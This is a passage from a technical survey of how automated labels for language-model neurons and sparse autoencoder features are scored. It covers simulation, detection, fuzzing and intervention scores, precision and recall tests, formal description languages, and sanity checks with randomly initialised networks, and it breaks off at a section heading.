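Leo Gao, a member of the OpenAI team, noticed early on that the labels tended to be too broad. The choice of evidence may contribute to this, since the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly give GPT-4 little evidence about where the neuron's activity stops. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), OpenAI got its best scores by showing GPT-4 only the top five excerpts, and adding excerpts with weaker activations lowered the scores.

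The score itself also penalises broad labels too lightly, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has pointed out. It gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" fits every strongly activating excerpt and is wrong only where "stop" follows some other word, which five random excerpts will rarely include. EleutherAI's own scoring methods, detection and fuzzing, give the judge model simpler questions and need less compute.

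OpenAI listed several other limits when it released the labels. A neuron might respond to many distinct concepts, or to one that people have no word for, and then no short label can be right. The labels describe neither a neuron's effects nor the mechanism that activates it. A high-scoring label therefore describes a correlation in one body of text, and could fail badly on other kinds of text. The method also used a great deal of computing, and OpenAI thought it was still a long way from detecting something like dishonesty in a model.

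### All and only

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tests how far a reader can rely on the high-scoring labels. It uses 300 labels sampled at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. The first test treats each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the label and on no other text.

To test whether a neuron activated on all strings that fit its label, the Stanford researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each one. To test whether it activated on no other strings, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. For labels about spelling,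 which language models judge badly, they wrote a program to do the checking.

Two numbers summarise the results for each label:

precision = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all fitting strings

recall = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all strings that activate the neuron

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. F1, their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the labels carried information about their neurons, but they were much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests.

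In OpenAI's defence, it had described these labels as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A label could be right about strong activity and still have poor recall because it misses weak activity. The low precision is harder to defend, because even a faint activation counted as a success and 36% of the strings that fit the labels didn't produce one. Weak activity can also matter, as Oikarinen and Weng found in their image model.

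F1 and GPT-4's score had a correlation of about −0.1 across the 300 labels, so choosing the highest-scoring labels among them would not have produced better ones. All 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the result doesn't rule out that a label scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.2.

### The pattern in the errors

One neuron had the label "days of the week", but it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it did not respond to days of the week that did not follow "on". Both kinds of error make sense if the neuron responds to something like "on" followed by a name. Days of the week often follow "on" in ordinary text, so the label fits the excerpts.

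For another label, "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one adjective or phrase. In one pair, the pandemic had a "negligible" impact on the economy in one sentence and a "drastic" impact in the other. The neuron's activations were similarly distributed on both halves of the pairs. Of 100 labels whose neurons also fired on text outside the label, at least six involved opposites. One neuron with a label for "below" was also active on "above".

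More often, the extra text was unrelated to the label but formed a coherent topic of its own, as would be expected if a single neuron helps store several concepts. Such a label needed a second idea, so rewording the first would not have fixed it. Labels about the form of words had higher precision than the others (0.78 against 0.62).

Neurons with similar labels might represent a concept together, even if each does so poorly alone. Huang and colleagues tested this by grouping neurons with similar labels and training a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to recognise text that fits the label. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons.

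| Neurons in the group | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Grouping neurons improved the results, but more for random neurons than for neurons chosen by their labels. With 16 neurons, choosing by label had almost no advantage left, because a trained probe can extract the concept from nearly any 16 neurons in the layer.

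### Why a false label can score 0.8 or more

The high scores and the low F1 are compatible. Huang and colleagues show why with an imaginary neuron that is active only on "2000" but that GPT-4 labels "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is false, so its precision would be 0.50 on a test set with equal numbers of "2000" and "2001".

OpenAI's score uses ten excerpts. The five strongly activating ones contain "2000", and the label predicts those correctly. The error can come to light only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If n% of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability of that is

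1 − (1 − n%)⁵ ≈ 5n%

Suppose that one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", so that n = 0.1. The probability that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is then 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the false half of the label is not tested, and the score can be a perfect 1. It would take about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including "2001" at least once.

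Even if a random excerpt happens to include a counterexample, a faulty label might still score well. Suppose each of the five top excerpts contains "2000" once, one random excerpt contains "2001" once, and GPT-4 predicts the same high activation for all six. Among 640 tokens, five predictions of activity are then correct and one is false, so the correlation is 0.91, which would still place the label among the best.

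Huang and colleagues generate test sentences from the label, so a case isn't missed just because it is rare in ordinary writing. If the label mentions 2001, for example, half of the test sentences contain "2001". A weakness of this method is that it depends on GPT-3.5 to produce suitable examples.

### Swapping activations between prompts

In the second test, the Stanford researchers checked whether the neurons cause GPT-2 to behave as their labels suggest. They used a form of activation patching called an *interchange intervention*. In their example, a neuron is labeled "years" and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one saved from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

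*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the answer changes to the one that belongs to the second prompt.

The experiments used six common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL performed without mistakes on the chosen inputs. One location task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". Each task had 256 pairs of prompts. Since a single neuron was unlikely to change an answer, the researchers swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer up to all of it. They chose the groups at random, by how confidently GPT-4's labels tied the neurons to the concept, or by how closely the neurons' measured activations followed the concept in the test prompts.

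On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as the random ones, beating them only on numbers. Neurons chosen by measured activations did much better than both throughout. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

The third method's success shows that these layers contained effective groups of neurons, but the labels didn't lead to them. If no group had done better than chance, the likely conclusion would have been that the concept was too widely spread for any selection to work. Someone who used the labels to decide which neurons to change when editing GPT-2's knowledge of capitals would have done about as well by picking neurons at random.

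The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the third method could use activations from the test prompts, while GPT-4 had written its labels from general text. OpenAI had also made clear that the labels weren't meant to describe effects. And although the labels failed on two tasks, the labelled neurons may matter in another. But none of this explains why the labels did no better than chance, since a neuron that does follow locations in the text ought to be a better candidate than a random one. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and they doubt that single neurons are the right thing to explain. They think the labels can still suggest hypotheses, but that anyone who bases decisions on them should know these results.

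### Is English the wrong language?

Huang and colleagues also object to writing explanations in natural language, because it is ambiguous. Even with a label that looks exact, such as "years between 2000 and 2003", anyone testing it must decide whether 2000 and 2003 count. Many of GPT-4's labels are much looser, and more than 30% contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might mean the ingredients of pizza, Italian food in general, or both.

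Another common form is a general category followed by a special case, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A reader can't tell from this whether the neuron should respond to a question mark, because either result would match half of the label. Atkinson and Feucht similarly complain that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague.

People clear up vague language by asking each other what they meant, but readers of a stored label can't do this. Explainers could use a stricter kind of English, with fixed meanings for words like "specifically". But readers would then have to learn the rules, and English would lose its main advantage, which is that people can already read it without training. Huang and colleagues conclude that it may be better to start with a language that has exact rules, such as a programming language.

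Vagueness can't account for most of the errors the Stanford researchers counted, because they had thrown out the ambiguous test sentences before calculating precision and recall. The labels were clear enough to test, and many were false. For example, "days of the week" is false of the neuron that responds to "on" and a name, and it would still be false if somebody rewrote it as a program that lists the seven days.

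Loose wording can also reflect how a neuron behaves, since its activity comes in degrees. GPT-4 labeled another neuron "geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai", which might be a fair summary if the neuron responds weakly to most places and strongly to Shanghai. A formal label that only divides text into matching and non-matching would lose that difference. To keep it, the label would need weights, like the weighted sums Oikarinen and Weng use as explanations.

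*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) puts the proposal into practice with a small language for describing features. A `symbol` matches an exact string, a `lexeme` matches any form of a word, and a `field` matches a category of meaning, such as colours. Users can put these in sequence, list them as alternatives or restrict them to a context. For example, "a time followed by p.m." becomes `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

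GPT-4o-mini described features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B in a formal language and in English. The formal descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones but shorter, with a median of 41 characters, against 55 for a method based on OpenAI's and 139 for a more recent one. They were also more consistent. When given different samples of text for the same feature, GPT-4o-mini produced identical formal descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the two English methods.

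Boggust and colleagues then gave descriptions of 12 features to 24 AI experts and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature, and one similar phrase that would not. On nine of the 12 features, people did at least as well with the formal description as with the English one. The English could be misread. For example, one feature was described as "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format", and one participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". Everyone who had the formal version included it. The participants needed little instruction and asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the formal ones, so a formal language seems to require less special training than feared, at least for experts.

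English descriptions did clearly better than formal ones on two features. One of these features was active on days of the week inside full sentences. Many people given the formal description, `[:field days of the week:]`, wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description mentioned "specific events", and people given it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

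The new language doesn't remove all vagueness, because the name of a `field` is an English word. For example, `[:field musician:]` described a feature that is active on the names of famous musicians, but a reader could reasonably expect it to respond to "guitarist" as well. Features that mix many concepts also remain a problem. For one of them, the explainer produced a long list of alternatives that included "by", "last", "then" and an opening bracket. The notation was correct, but the list had no evident meaning.

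## EleutherAI's cheaper scores for millions of features

OpenAI's simulation score requires a predicted activation for every token, which makes it too expensive for the millions of features in large sparse autoencoders. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, and released software that could do it for $1,300 with an open model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the full method. Most of the saving comes from asking a judge model yes-or-no questions instead of having it predict an activation for every token. The cheaper scores are good at detecting labels that are too narrow but poor at detecting ones that are too broad.

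### Forty excerpts and a label

The subject models were Gemma 2 9b and Llama 3.1 8B, with sparse autoencoders of 16,000 to 262,000 features. Paulo and colleagues ran the models on 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. In Gemma's 131,000-feature autoencoder, 15% of the features in an average layer were never active. The figure fell to 1% with text closer to the autoencoder's training data, so most of the inactive features could be activated by the right text.

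For each remaining feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature was active. Double angle brackets marked the active tokens, and a list after each excerpt gave their activation strengths. Features that respond to something more than 32 tokens back can't get a good label this way, and Paulo and colleagues left them for later work.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. One Gemma feature is most active on the word "buffer". The explainer used the feature's strongest excerpts to write a label about things that separate or protect, which was right about the strongest activity but missed the rest. When the excerpts were sampled from the whole range of activity, they also included "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and the explainer added these to the label. The label's accuracy on detection, a test described below, rose from 0.74 to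 0.93.

A wider sample can also hide the pattern. For a second feature, the explainer used the strongest excerpts to write a label about food, often leftovers, and the label scored 0.89. When given a random sample of active excerpts, it wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

Over about 500 features, labels written from the strongest excerpts had a median accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for labels written from either a random sample or equal numbers of excerpts from ten levels of strength. Labels from the strongest excerpts were more accurate on inactive text but less accurate on weakly active text. OpenAI had got better scores from the strongest excerpts alone, but half of its test excerpts were strongly active, and labels tend to score best on excerpts like those they were written from.

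### Four ways to test when a feature is active

Paulo and colleagues treat a feature's label as a classifier that should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Each feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting whether it is active matters more than predicting how strongly.

In *detection*, the judge sees the label and five excerpts, and marks each excerpt 1 if it fits the label or 0 if it doesn't. The full test uses 100 active excerpts, ten from each level of strength, and 100 random inactive ones. The judge's instructions include a practice example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The table shows shortened excerpts from that example with the correct answers, and adds the verdicts of two imaginary judges.

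| Excerpt | Correct answer | Strict judge | Loose judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "names of months used in The Lord of the Rings" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "videos about recent tragedies" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "tackle Byron Bell at tackle and guard Amini" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The strict judge accepts only tight ends, so it misses the last excerpt. The loose judge accepts any football position, so it wrongly includes the defensive end. The label has the "category, specifically a special case" form that Huang and colleagues criticised, and it leads to an error under either reading. Many researchers report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive excerpts. It is 0.75 for the strict judge and 0.83 for the loose one.

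*Fuzzing* tests whether the label picks out the right words within an excerpt, which detection doesn't. The judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked, either those on which the feature is active or others, and must say whether every marked token fits the label. A label with the right topic and the wrong words can pass detection but should fail fuzzing.

A label can also score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. One feature's label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The feature was active on "is" in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". When "is" was marked, the judge agreed that it was a linking verb, and the label scored 0.90 on fuzzing. The label described the right kind of word but too little of its context, so without the marks the judge rejected such sentences and accepted others on which the feature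 was inactive. The detection score was 0.43.

The other two scores involve no question. For *surprisal*, a language model reads an excerpt twice, once after the label and once after the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should make active text easier to predict:

gain(x) = log p(x | label) − log p(x | placeholder)

The score is the probability that a random active excerpt has a larger gain than a random inactive one, so chance level is 0.5. For *embedding*, a small model converts the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The score is the probability that an active excerpt is closer to the label than an inactive one.

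Both scores catch labels about the wrong subject, but they can let through a label with the right subject and the wrong words, since a shared subject may be enough to raise the gain or the similarity. One label about words of movement and connection scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation, because the simulator picked the wrong words. Embedding can also reject accurate labels about grammar. A label for a feature active on connecting words such as "plus" scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, since sentences containing "plus" can be about anything.

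### Features with no visible pattern in their inputs

A label can pass all four of these tests and still be wrong about what the feature causes. Some features have an effect that is easy to describe, even though the text that activates them seems to have nothing in common. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a family of small open models. It was active on function words and punctuation, and the explainer found no pattern. After the explainer received a list of words that the feature makes more likely, including "her", "she" and "herself", it changed its label to mention female pronouns.

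Detection is the wrong test for a label that describes a feature's effect on the model's output. The Pythia feature is active before a pronoun might appear, so a judge would have to work out from the preceding words whether "she" was about to become more likely. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma feature that makes the model write words related to reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6. They argue that a feature's effects may remain possible to describe as models improve, whereas describing its inputs means approximating all the computation that leads up to it.

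*Intervention scoring* tests a label against the feature's effect.

1. Take 40 excerpts on which the feature is active, and cut each one off at the first active token.
2. For ten of them, amplify the feature and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. The explainer writes a label from these lists, without being told what the feature responds to.
3. For the other 30, let the subject model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
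4. Give each continuation to a scoring model, and record how probable it finds the label as a description of what the passage has too much of.

The score is the average rise in the log probability of the label:

S = average of [log p(label | amplified text) − log p(label | normal text)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scoring model gives the label "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after a normal continuation and 0.004 after an amplified one. That pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A label unrelated to the effect should score about zero.

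Amplifying any feature strongly enough can make a model repeat one word, which would be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore limit the amplification, adjusting its strength for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities have changed by a set amount. They compare only features with the same set amount. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same control when they asked a judge to match descriptions to text generated with features amplified.

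In layer 32 of Gemma, intervention scores were higher for features from the trained autoencoder than for features from one with random weights, and higher for features' own labels than for labels swapped between features. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The explainer could describe the effects of many features that had poor labels for their inputs, so a low detection or fuzzing score is weak evidence that a feature is meaningless.

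Intervention scoring catches labels that name the wrong effect, even when they correctly describe the inputs that activate the feature. It doesn't test claims about when the feature is active, so it misses false ones. It probably also misses some labels that are too broad, because text full of "she" and "her" makes both the labels "pronouns" and "female pronouns" more likely. It measures only how amplifying the feature affects the next few words, which may differ from what the feature does at its usual strength.

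Labels for a feature's effects can also help find text that activates it, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for Gemma features with no previously known activating text.

### Costs, agreement and results

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each, with Llama 70B as the judge. They also computed rank correlations between the scores of 800 labels and compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels.

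| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 1 | 0.60 |

Getting the lower price for simulation requires token probabilities that the companies behind the strongest closed models don't provide. Writing labels for a million features costs about $200, much less than scoring those labels.

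Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on which words are active. It also agreed best with human ratings, but those ratings are little help in judging overly broad labels because raters had no option for "too broad". Their four options ranged from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens.

Stronger explainer models wrote better labels, but the improvement beyond Llama 70B was small. Median detection accuracy was 0.70 for labels by Llama 8B, 0.74 for Llama 70B and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Labels by people scored 0.74, and random labels 0.51. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not clearly improve the scores, and neither did showing it 60 excerpts instead of 40.

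Scores depended more on which component was explained. Sparse autoencoder features had median detection scores of 0.70 to 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 for neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token. In Gemma, the larger autoencoder scored 0.74 and the smaller one 0.70. These gaps suggest that features are easier to describe than neurons, but not that features reveal what a model has learned, because features of untrained networks can score about as well.

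### Why broad labels score well

Suppose a feature is active on one excerpt in a thousand, and its label fits that excerpt and nine others. Ninety per cent of the text that fits the label then leaves the feature inactive. A random sample of 100 inactive excerpts will contain, on average, only 0.9 that fit the label. A perfect judge would get all the active excerpts right and 99.1 of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of

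(100 + 99.1) / 200 ≈ 0.996

Now suppose the label is too narrow and fits only half of the active text. The judge misses 50 active excerpts, and the accuracy is

(50 + 100) / 200 = 0.75

So detection penalises narrow labels heavily and broad ones hardly at all. This may explain part of the advantage Paulo and colleagues found for wider samples of excerpts, which tend to produce broader labels. They acknowledge that random inactive text has this weakness.

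Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for this weakness. They started with correct labels for which inputs matched a concept, then wrongly marked other inputs at random as matches until there were twice as many. Any sound measure should then give a lower score. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of the neurons and other units tested, while F1 did so for more than 99%. In the example above, F1 would be 0.18, but only if active and inactive text appear in their natural proportions, which for that feature would mean about 100,000 inactive excerpts for every 100 active ones.

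Using harder negative examples is a remedy that takes less compute. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that don't activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do, and report that these are better for refuting false labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results on random negatives separately from results on text that activates a similar feature but not the one being tested.

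The second kind of negative also addresses a problem with true labels, which is that one label can fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. The experts' notes record differences between them, such as activity in algebra or in scientific writing, but the label alone doesn't show which feature it describes. Detection can't reveal this problem, because the same label can predict each feature well.

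McCann proposes a *discrimination score*. The judge compares a text that activates only the labelled feature with one that activates only a similar feature, and picks the one that fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet tried the score on labels written by language models, and estimates that it would take about 32 times as many calls to the judge as detection does.

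Negative examples can also be easy to identify for reasons unrelated to meaning. Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. In 91% of the active excerpts, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had judged the excerpts averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.

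The few excerpts where the rule gave the wrong answer showed no sign that the judges had relied on position. Paulo and colleagues also found that random labels scored close to chance, which suggests that judges read the label. The finding matters more for interpreting scores, because 0.84 is unimpressive when a rule that never sees the label gets 0.98 on the same test. Chen also found that the current version of EleutherAI's software tests each label on 50 excerpts, 10 of which it has already shown to the explainer.

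### The score in use in 2026

Researchers now use detection to compare whole networks as well as single labels. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active pass on a signal for each token. They hoped this would force each neuron to specialise.

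The researchers picked 100 neurons at random. GPT-4o-mini labelled each neuron from the excerpts that activated it most strongly, then used the label to classify 20 new excerpts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The researchers did the same for ordinary dense models, which have no limit on active neurons.

| Model | Mean accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
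| Dense, same number of neurons | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Dense, equally good at predicting text | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

The largest gap is between 0.866 and 0.565, but the smallest model differs from the sparse one in size as well as sparsity. The dense model with the same number of neurons is a better comparison for testing the effect of sparsity, and the gap of 0.20 is still well outside the margin of error.

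The test is lenient about individual labels, however. Korznikov and colleagues favoured strongly active excerpts in both the labelling and the test, so a label could miss weak activity with little loss in score. For example, one neuron is most active on "lesson" in phrases like "learned a hard lesson", and weakly active on "that" in "learned that". A label that mentions only "lesson" would miss the second use. Ten silent excerpts are also too few to reveal most overly broad labels. The test may have been harder for the dense neurons, because a neuron active on much of the text has fewer silent excerpts that look obviously different from its active ones.

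Scores called "detection" can measure different things in different papers, which makes them hard to compare. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses plain accuracy and analyzes labels only for features that score above 0.7. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 adjusted for how often each feature is active. A label ten times too broad could easily pass the first paper's threshold if the inactive excerpts were random, but its F1 score would be low if that score reflected the feature's true rarity.

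## Testing the scores on untrained networks and wrong labels

Researchers have tested explanation scores on cases where they knew how the scores should change. In some experiments, the subject model had random weights, so its features couldn't reflect anything it had learned. In others, researchers damaged a correct label by a known amount or replaced it with a label written for another feature. The scores often stayed high when they should have dropped.

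### Pythia with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each model.

- Step 0 has the weights that Pythia had before its first training step, which its developers published.
- Re-randomised, including embeddings: random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
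- Re-randomised, excluding embeddings: as above, except that the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back keep their trained values.
- The control has all its trained weights, but each token enters as a fresh list of random numbers, so the word "small" looks different to the model every time it occurs.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and judge the labels. The main score was fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the label. They reported it as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item is rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

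The results for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier finding, which Heap and colleagues cite, that such scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

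### What an untrained network still passes on

An untrained network can't predict text, but it preserves some information about its input. The token "small" always enters as the same vector, even if that vector is random. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what was there, so a trace of the vector survives into later layers, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. In the control, a token no longer always enters as the same vector, and the scores fall to chance.

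Some simple algebra shows why random weights can leave the structure of a text intact. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list, mostly zeros, that records which tokens or topics are present, and D packs this list into fewer numbers. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, and only the directions that encode it are different. An autoencoder that could find z in the original activations may therefore find it in the new ones too.

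Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which Heap and colleagues studied in small artificial networks. There, the outputs of a random network looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were pure noise, so random networks may create some of the apparent structure as well as preserving it. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

One feature in layer 4 of the Step 0 model is active on the word "papers", and the explainer's label for it begins by naming that word. The label correctly describes when the feature is active and would probably predict its activity well. But it doesn't describe a learned computation, because the model had not been trained. A reader would be wrong only to take a high score as evidence that Pythia has learned a concept of papers.

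Other labels for the random models described even the activations poorly. A feature in one random version is active on the token "Stark", and the passages that activate it most strongly mention the town of Starkville, a lighting firm called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The explainer described it as "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another feature is active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov", and its label lists common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". Both features responded only to a string of letters, but the explainer gave each a category of meaning.

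### A rough measure of abstractness

Since single-token features are so easy to label, Heap and colleagues looked for a number that would set them apart. They used the *entropy* of a feature's activity across different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest passages. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is split equally among eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3.

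Average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, as it should if later layers respond to more abstract things, but tended to stay low in the random models. In the random versions of the largest model, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its label usually scored. The trained version also had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels. These features, which the average score doesn't reveal, are the best candidates for something the model learned.

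Entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The control had the highest entropy because its features were active on tokens with nothing in common, so a high value is weak evidence of abstractness unless the label also scores well. A low value can also mislead. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", which would have an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context.

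The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like a criticism of autoencoders. In an online discussion at the time, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several participants replied that the problem was the scoring. One comment predicted that features from random networks would look much worse on inspection. The current title refers only to the metrics, and Heap and colleagues say that trained models may well contain features that random ones lack. As a contrast, they mention chess, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. This may be because a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, doesn't correspond to a rare token, as many ideas in language do.

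### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained subject model but made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds.

- Frozen decoder: the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
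- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the decoder and the level at which each feature becomes active.

To score the labels, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from the excerpts that activated them most strongly, then used each description to classify 50 excerpts where the feature was active and 50 random ones where it was inactive. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Some of the restricted autoencoders' labels sounded abstract, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". This is less surprising than it would be in Heap's experiment, because the activations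 came from a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and already reflected what Gemma had learned.

The table gives three other measures for the same layer of Gemma. *Variance explained* measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. *Probing* measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment (chance accuracy is 0.5). *Editing* measures how well a change to the features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

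| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match the trained autoencoder, and that these measures can't be used to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The second conclusion is sound, but the first is overstated. It relies on taking the best restricted version for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing. In their own tests, across three layers and two subject models, the trained autoencoder did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

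The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If r is a feature's starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the feature can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This direction keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r and has a similarity of 0.6 with u. In a 2,304-dimensional space such as Gemma-2-2B's, the similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.02. A feature can therefore satisfy the rule and still align with a meaningful direction far more closely than chance would predict. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with u, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

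The frozen random encoder is the most informative comparison for judging labels, because a label describes when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and both versions with a restricted decoder still had a trainable encoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore fell when the activity pattern was random, though 30% is still high for features that were never trained to respond to anything.

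The gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is too small to support a strong conclusion either way. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features of a small Pythia model on four collections of text, and the mean detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688. The scores of individual features varied much more. When they drew two random samples of excerpts from the same collection, the ten highest-scoring features on one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring on the other. Together, such choices affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did, for every score and both models they tested.

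### Damaging a correct label

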